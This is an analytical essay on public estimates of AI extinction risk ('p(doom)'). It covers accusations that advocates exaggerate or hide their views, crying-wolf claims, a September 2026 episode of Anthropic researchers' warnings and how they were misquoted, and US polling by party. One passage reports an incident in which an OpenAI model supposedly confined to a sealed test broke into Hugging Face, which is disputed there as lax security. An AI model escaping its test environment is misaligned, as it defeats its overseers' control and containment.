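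Hinton's case counts against the idea that extinction warnings are only a big-company plot. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a subtler charge. He accused Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research, which would make them Baptists in Andreessen's terms.

### The charge that advocates hide high estimates

Other critics think advocates say too little. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, claimed that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was "more than a 10% chance we all die". They said the same people endorsed milder policies in public, and argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every statement is true.

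Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", in which a company promises to test its models and slow down or stop if it can't handle the dangers it finds. They thought politicians who saw safety experts praising such policies would conclude that experts considered it acceptable to carry on.

A reader of the post objected that people can honestly support their second choice. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. He also thought "misleading" would be a fairer word than "lying". Another critic said that many of the people the post accused think measures other than a pause could bring the risk below 10%. If so, they were recommending milder policies because they believed in them.

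Leahy and Alfour complained most about the silence of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. Christiano answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if companies built AI later and more slowly. His public estimate is high, at 46%, and the dispute was really about whether he should have called for a halt.

Better evidence of understatement comes from people who work on policy. One commenter, who had interviewed some of them while evaluating grants, guessed that many who stressed the danger of AI-designed bioweapons were more worried about AI taking over, and chose bioweapons because politicians would take the subject seriously. They did believe in the danger they described. But a politician who knew that an adviser expected a takeover might well have acted differently. Schneider's doubts raised the same problem in the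 opposite direction.

The commenters also argued over a Senate hearing at which Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, how much risk human-level AI posed. Matheny said he didn't know and called it a really difficult question. One commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's real view and another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie, but nobody produced a private estimate from Matheny that would settle the dispute.

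*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes people in the community as "far too cowardly", especially in policy. Its author had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. Alfour (2026) made a similar complaint that February in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, saying that policy groups cared too much about respectability when most politicians had never heard of the risk.

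The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, made candour an explicit policy in its 2024 communications strategy. Advisers had told MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility, but it replied, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." It accepted that officials might stop inviting it to meetings. It also wanted to argue with very technical audiences, who could hold it to a high standard, and to hire writers who restrict themselves to valid arguments.

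MIRI's promise not to shade the truth gives outsiders a standard to hold it to, although a dishonest group could publish the same promise. If a leaked email showed that MIRI's leaders privately put the risk at 10%, its credibility would suffer much more than that of a group that had promised nothing. But MIRI's staff could keep the promise, fully believe their written claim that building misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone", and still be wrong.

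MIRI also says that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public. Hendrycks made a similar claim in May 2023, when he told the *New York Times* that "many people privately would express concerns", as quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Both have an interest in claiming silent allies, which makes their testimony somewhat less reliable. Still, the limited testimony about the private beliefs of AI risk advocates mostly suggests that they are more worried than they say in public.

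### Crying wolf

Another complaint is that people have heard such warnings before. At a *New York Times* summit in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that everything "from trains to electricity" was once considered the end of the world. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist who chaired the discussion, said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world and people were starting to discount the warnings.

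Someone who shares the advocates' worries reviewed the earlier scares to see whether experts had feared anything comparable. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws made "insane persons" travel in separate carriages. New Yorkers feared electricity after overhead wires killed several people. But the review found no sign that experts had expected either technology to end the world.

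A substantial share of AI experts are worried about the technology's dangers, whereas leading physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, posed no danger. A man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider in 2008 because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He had a minor in physics and had made his career in nuclear medicine.

This answers Guo's comparison but doesn't show that the AI experts are right. It also leaves out the best precedent, nuclear winter. Eminent scientists did write that they could not exclude human extinction in that case, and later studies gave that possibility less support. But those scientists were warning about weapons designed to destroy cities.

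Roose's complaint is about AI itself, and it needs examples of failed predictions. The same defender looked at several articles and posts accusing advocates of crying wolf, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. A public request on Twitter produced no clear example either. Critics usually point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI delayed releasing in 2019 because it was "too dangerous". But OpenAI was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Hinton, another frequent target, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so that prediction can't fail before 2043.

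The search was limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were probably sympathetic. It still turned up some overreach by campaigners. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had proposed strict rules for a category of models that it thought could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned, and companies had already released some models big enough to fall into it. A reader added that an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had made a laboratory experiment look like a real escape attempt, though another reader thought the post was a fair summary.

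The public may mistake a proposal to regulate a model for a prediction that it will kill people. If a campaigner demands emergency rules for a model that soon looks harmless, listeners will remember a false alarm. Advocates can avoid some of this by saying that a rule is meant to guard against a disaster that probably won't happen.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a warning that put the risk at 10%, so Roose's listeners are discounting such warnings too much if they treat each harmless release as a failed prediction. They would be right to discount someone who had been nearly certain that a particular model would be fatal. The advocates' defender conceded that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035.

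### Would a higher number help?

Many people who worry about AI think a 1% to 5% risk of catastrophe is enough to justify action, in which case they would gain little by inflating it. Even Narayanan and Kapoor write that if policymakers accepted a 1% risk of such a catastrophe, the implications would be "drastic" and could include stopping AI development. That is why they try so hard to show that the 1% has no basis.

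But whether inflation changes the answer depends on what the policy costs. Suppose that a long halt to AI development would halve the risk of extinction, but would also cost 5 million lives by delaying new medicines. (Both figures are invented.) With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would be:

If the risk is 0.01%: 8 billion × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 400,000

If the risk is 1%: 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.5 = 40 million

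If the risk is 10%: 8 billion × 0.1 × 0.5 = 400 million

The halt is worth it if the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, but not if it is 0.01%. An advocate who privately believed the 0.01% figure would therefore gain a great deal by exaggerating it to 1%, while Hinton or Amodei could divide their estimates by ten and still reach the same conclusion.

People don't necessarily decide this way. One campaigner says that many are willing to gamble on superintelligent AI if there is "only a 10%" chance of extinction, so he tells them his actual estimate, which is about 90%. The campaigner whose estimate crept up suspects that some of her libertarian colleagues need doom to be nearly certain before they can justify stopping anyone from building AI. Another member of the community didn't recognise this description, and said that people there commonly argue from 1%, 5% or 10%. If the campaigner is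 right about some of her colleagues, they convinced themselves that doom was nearly certain before trying to convince anyone else.

Audiences also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. If 15% can sound reassuring, an advocate who raises an estimate from 10% to 15% may achieve nothing.

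Advocates can also warn of catastrophe without giving a probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence in a poll for the AI Policy Institute two months later. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the statement doesn't call for any sacrifice.

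Advocates who mainly want to move people may do better to talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't easily connect the danger to their lives. People become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, written in March 2026, Ng cites a large British study with a similar result and expects campaigners to shift to other subjects as a result. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to groups that survey the public to find which fear works best. A campaigner who expects extinction but talks about lost jobs because that polls better hasn't inflated any probability, but her listeners still wouldn't know what she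 fears most.

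## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

Until September 2026, people argued about p(doom) mostly in research circles, policy meetings and technology blogs. Then two researchers posted about it on X within a couple of hours of each other, and the subject reached evening television.

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in a post on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were acting irresponsibly and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The people building AI, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who sounded sensible in the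 press expressed fear in private. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied less than an hour and a half later, going by the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to TMTPost's Chinese report *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he also said that today's models pose little risk and that he was worried about superintelligence emerging once AI could improve itself.

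A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) noted that OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings days earlier.

### How the date moved

Coxon gave a date but no probability, and his statement was a claim about what his colleagues believed, not a forecast. Hubinger gave a probability for a later date, September 2036. Someone who skims both posts can easily attach Hubinger's probability to Coxon's earlier date.

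The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's 10% figure with a 2030 deadline and attributed the result to Coxon, who had given no percentage. The article reported Hubinger's figure correctly. Axios wrote that all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", then quoted Hubinger's "next decade" a few lines later. Shendruk had made the same mistake while arguing that readers should ignore the number. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* made the opposite error, extending Coxon's deadline by several years.

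The change of date matters more than it may seem to. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's decade, the part falling before the end of 2030, about 4.3 years away, would be:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

So a journalist who writes "10% by 2030" more than doubles the risk for that period. Hubinger didn't say how he would spread the risk over the decade, and he may well expect it to be uneven, but nothing he wrote supports 10% by 2030.

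The misquotation could also hurt his credibility later. In January 2031, people who remember the headline will think his deadline has passed, though it will be more than five years away. Even when the real deadline passes without a catastrophe, a 10% warning should lose very little credibility.

Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* pointed out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company one. The computer scientist Cal Newport nonetheless attributed it to the company and presented it as a threat in a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. A company that builds something its own staff think might kill everyone is arguably imposing a risk on other people, which is a serious charge, but Hubinger's statement was not a threat because he expressed a fear and not an intention to cause harm.

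### Marketing or a blunder

Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing. These explanations conflict because an employee who blurts out something damaging is probably saying what he thinks.

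The claim that extinction warnings are marketing is an old one, and it doesn't explain Hubinger's post well. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but it is harder to see why they would like to hear from the head of the relevant team that nobody knows how to control its successors. The claim explains Coxon's post even less well, since he called the company irresponsible.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, made a subtler version of the argument on 10 September. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that at least some of these companies "really believe this kind of thing", but objected to the effect. He thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more every time somebody says AI will kill everyone. But the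 models also kept getting better, which is a simpler reason to invest, so the pattern he describes doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment. If he is right, though, sincere people could do this harm without exaggerating.

Ioan Marc Jones, a writer for the British campaign Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", his term for hyperbolic self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is. His *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) lists failed predictions by technology executives, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to eradicate spam within two years and Elon Musk's claim, 15 years ago, that someone would walk on Mars within ten. These examples show that executives make bad forecasts, but they are promises of benefits rather than warnings of catastrophe. Jones also mentions warnings about lost jobs and "unimaginable risks", but gives no deadline that has passed. He says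 that people increasingly don't know what to believe, but cites no poll. He believes that AI could help to build bioweapons or attack infrastructure, and worries that exaggeration makes those dangers harder to take seriously.

### Where the number came from

The science writer Philip Ball thought both men had acted in good faith. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) mostly criticized journalists for not asking Hubinger how he arrived at a figure that seemed "plucked out of thin air". The engineer Jake Gold objected to the figure itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) wrote that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting such events.

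Axios partly defended the figure, saying that inside an AI lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That may explain why Hubinger chose 10%, but it supports Gold's complaint about how people heard it. Axios also noted that passengers would understand the same odds quite differently if they came from Boeing's head of safety before take-off. If Hubinger meant "I have very little idea, but the risk is not small", saying "I personally think" did little to make that clear to an audience of millions.

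Marcus, Ball and Jones complained that nobody had explained how AI would kill everyone. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model, supposedly confined to a sealed test, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball was unconvinced and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On that account, the incident is evidence of bad security but falls far short of showing how AI could kill eight billion people. Security experts consulted for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* likewise thought that the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

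People who share Coxon's fear often reply that a novice can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because the novice knows the rules and has seen grandmasters win, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence, and "losing" covers many outcomes short of extinction. The lack of a scenario is a good reason to doubt the 10% figure, but not to doubt that Hubinger believes it.

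Ball also repeated science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's worry that talk of extinction obscures fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little support to the idea that such talk makes readers worry less about those harms, and the polls that followed Coxon's post don't support it either. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Ball could still be right about legislators and newspapers.

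### A view the field had held for years

Nothing in the two posts was new to people who followed the subject. In the October essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a panic after books and summits had discussed the same danger for years. Hinton, who backed Hubinger's figure on the BBC, had already given estimates in the same range. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

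Many people in the field had said they believed in the danger before there was anything to sell, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff invented it to sell shares. Marketing could still explain the timing of a post or how a company responded to it.

It isn't evidence that the 10% is right. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate for so long that it now believes its own myth. His article for *The New World* goes further, under a heading that says working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Both claims are that people in the industry are mistaken, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a more careful version of that argument.

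### Evidence that they meant it

The best evidence of Coxon's sincerity is that he gave up his Anthropic shares. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of them would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years first and presumably kept their shares. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the shares and then resigned, although the weeks before a share sale were also a good time to be heard.

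He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit from having frightened people if fear really does raise the value of AI companies. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and called for nothing that would obviously help it, so the shares are a weak reason to doubt him. He was also fairly restrained about what he had seen. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he feared what competitive pressure would do in future. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he never called either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. He could easily have exaggerated here, since few outsiders could have contradicted him.

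Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less. His admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence might have hurt him at work, which makes it better evidence of his sincerity than the words "really do earnestly". Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so when the company sold its shares. The question is fair because Thomas gives up nothing by making this statement until someone offers him the trade.

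Several other insiders backed Coxon's claim about what people in the industry think. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called his view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also worried but wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, which at least suggests that the insiders weren't repeating an agreed figure. These people chose to reply, and colleagues who didn't take Coxon seriously had less reason to, so we can't infer what thousands of employees believe from the nine people named in Zeteo's article.

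They also agreed only that "AI could kill all humans", which someone who puts the chance at 1% can accept without endorsing Hubinger's estimate of 10%. Hubinger used "we" for the possibility but "I personally" for the 10%.

Coxon and Marks both said that people inside the companies, especially senior people, were more frightened than the public knew. Axios's reporters, who had been talking to dozens of insiders for months, found them increasingly "spooked". These accounts are hearsay and could be mistaken, but they match earlier testimony that people worried about AI tend to tone down their worries in public. Critics who accuse advocates of exaggerating almost never have evidence about what those advocates privately believe, and nobody has produced a message in which Coxon or Hubinger gave a colleague a lower estimate than they gave publicly.

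### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Alfour had complained about in 2023, also spoke up. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that same week. In November, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026).

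This forecast expires in November 2029. It is easier to check than Hubinger's because the deadline is seven years sooner and a takeover might leave people alive to record it. Coxon's claim about what "could" happen by the end of the decade can't be proved wrong, because surviving doesn't show that people were never in danger.

Christiano's forecast still has a gap, since "high" isn't a number. Suppose a listener starts with even odds between Christiano's figure and a risk of 1% over the three years, and nothing happens. How far the listener's belief in Christiano should fall depends on what he meant:

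| If "high" means | Belief in his figure after three quiet years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% |

Listeners who took Christiano to mean 80% will feel badly misled in 2029, while those who took him to mean 20% will have learned little. He could avoid this dispute by giving a number and defining "takeover" before the deadline. If he waits until afterwards, critics will reasonably suspect that he chose the number to fit the outcome.

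### What Americans thought before September

Many Americans were worried about extinction before Coxon resigned. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so most of the 53% had presumably not given up using AI.

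Someone who puts extinction at 1% can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely, so a poll question about concern can't show whether the public's estimate is close to Hubinger's.

Party made little difference to concern about AI in 2025. In June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said that AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In data collected in October, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Some 2025 polls found small gaps. In EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, Democrats were six to nine points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to do more harm than good to the economy, the environment or themselves.

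Opinion of AI then soured, still before the warnings. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about its 2023 level. Questions closer to the subject of the warnings also showed modest party gaps. In a YouGov survey that was online by March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In May, an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI development was moving too fast.

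### The polls after the warnings

In a Politico poll published on 16 September, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). That is ten points above the Yahoo figure, but people can see a "real possibility" of something they think unlikely, so the difference is not evidence of a rise. The poll also came out only eight days after Coxon's post, and some interviews may have taken place before many people had heard of it.

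Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Agreement is easy when the question asks only about a potential threat, so the 38% who were "very" concerned are probably the better measure of alarm. Quinnipiac also asked, as it had in March, whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The share saying more harm was 53%, little changed over six months that included the Coxon affair. In October an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov's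 figure in May was 71%, although the two pollsters' results aren't directly comparable.

The warnings didn't obviously turn Americans against AI in general, but they may have made people take its dangers more seriously. In an Economist poll taken after the warnings, on 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

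The best evidence of change comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

| Pollster | When | What people said | Democrats (or liberals) | Republicans (or conservatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
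| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov | By March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov | 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The gap between the parties in the table grows from one point in 2025 to nine in May and 24 in September, but the questions changed each time, so the figures may not show a widening divide. The September figure also counts only the most worried answer, which can exaggerate a gap. If, to invent some numbers, 80% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans thought the risks at least somewhat serious, the parties would differ by only five points on that measure, despite the 24-point gap on "very". "AI risks"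 also includes lost jobs and higher power bills as well as extinction.

The two YouGov figures on ending humanity are more comparable. Worry went from 3 points higher among conservatives to 17 points higher among liberals, which looks like partisan sorting. However, YouGov's headline comparison gives only the years, so it is unclear whether liberals became more worried before or after 8 September.

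### Why the gap might have opened

Between 2023 and 2026, Americans heard about Hinton's resignation, the statement comparing AI to nuclear war, and a bestselling book that said everyone would die. If people had grown tired of exaggerated warnings, concern should have fallen in some group. Conservatives' concern fell by one point, which is well within ordinary polling error. On climate change, by contrast, Republicans became less likely to accept human-caused warming as Democrats became more likely to. Conservatives may still have lost trust in AI warnings, if real progress in AI raised their concern by about as much as distrust lowered it, but the figures can be explained without assuming this.

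The September warnings can't fully explain the party gap, since smaller gaps had appeared by March and May. They might have widened it, but to find out, a pollster would have needed to ask both parties the same question just before and just after Coxon's post.

Cues from politicians fit the pattern better. The Trump administration strongly favoured AI development, and its AI czar had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier. Republicans who took that cue would have had a reason to stay calm while others grew more worried. Liberals may have been reacting against the administration, much as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted against Democrats on climate change. That would explain why it was liberals whose views shifted in YouGov's comparison.

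The September episode gave the public new partisan cues. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. He told the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts were saying this. Marcus reported that people "apparently on the right" were spreading falsehoods about Coxon's career and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone who heard only this would associate the warning with the Democrats without learning whether it was accurate.

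Views of AI companies may matter as well, though it isn't obvious in which direction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. The second figure would be strange if people had dismissed extinction warnings as self-interested talk from those leaders. Distrust probably makes many people more worried, because they don't want those companies building something dangerous. People can believe that the companies are hyping their products and still think the products are dangerous.

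Trust in the government could explain more of the party difference. In polling published by June 2026, CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Democrats and independents mostly shared that doubt, but Republicans were divided. People who expect their own side to keep a technology under control have less reason to call its risks very serious. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, which pollsters could test.

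Politico's poll most directly supports rivalry with China as the explanation, but this rivalry explains views about policy better than views about danger. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. Someone can believe there is a 10% risk of extinction and still want to race if they think China would otherwise build the same thing less carefully. The rivalry could also affect views about danger, since people who dislike a remedy often come to doubt the problem. Some conservatives, for example, seem to have come to doubt climate change because they disliked climate regulation.

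Partisan cues have the most support of these explanations, mainly because they account for whose opinions changed. The evidence is a handful of percentages, with no experiment to test it. The explanations also overlap, since a Republican may want to beat China because Trump does.

### Trust in the people who gave the warnings

None of these figures measures whether Americans trusted Coxon, Hubinger or Christiano, or whether they trusted AI researchers more or less after September. Quinnipiac's question about company leaders comes closest but is a poor substitute. Coxon had resigned in protest at what those leaders were doing, so people who didn't trust them might have found him more believable.

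The figures also don't separate people who had heard the warnings from those who hadn't, or show what listeners thought the warnings said. Someone who remembers "10% by 2030" will judge Hubinger on a different date from someone who remembers "more than 10% by 2036", and someone who remembers "AI will kill everyone by 2030" will judge him much more harshly. Jones says the public has become suspicious of inflated claims, while Marcus thinks the publicity worked too well. Both could be partly right about different people, but a poll that measures only concern can't distinguish a listener who trusted the warnings from one who was already frightened and thinks Coxon is a fool.

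A pollster could still collect most of the missing data by surveying the same people twice, now and when the three years in Christiano's Toronto warning are up. The survey would ask what they heard, which date and number they remember, and how much they trust the researchers who said it. It would have been best to start before the parties began to divide. Judging by YouGov's figures, they may already have begun, but nobody yet knows how the division will affect trust when a deadline passes.
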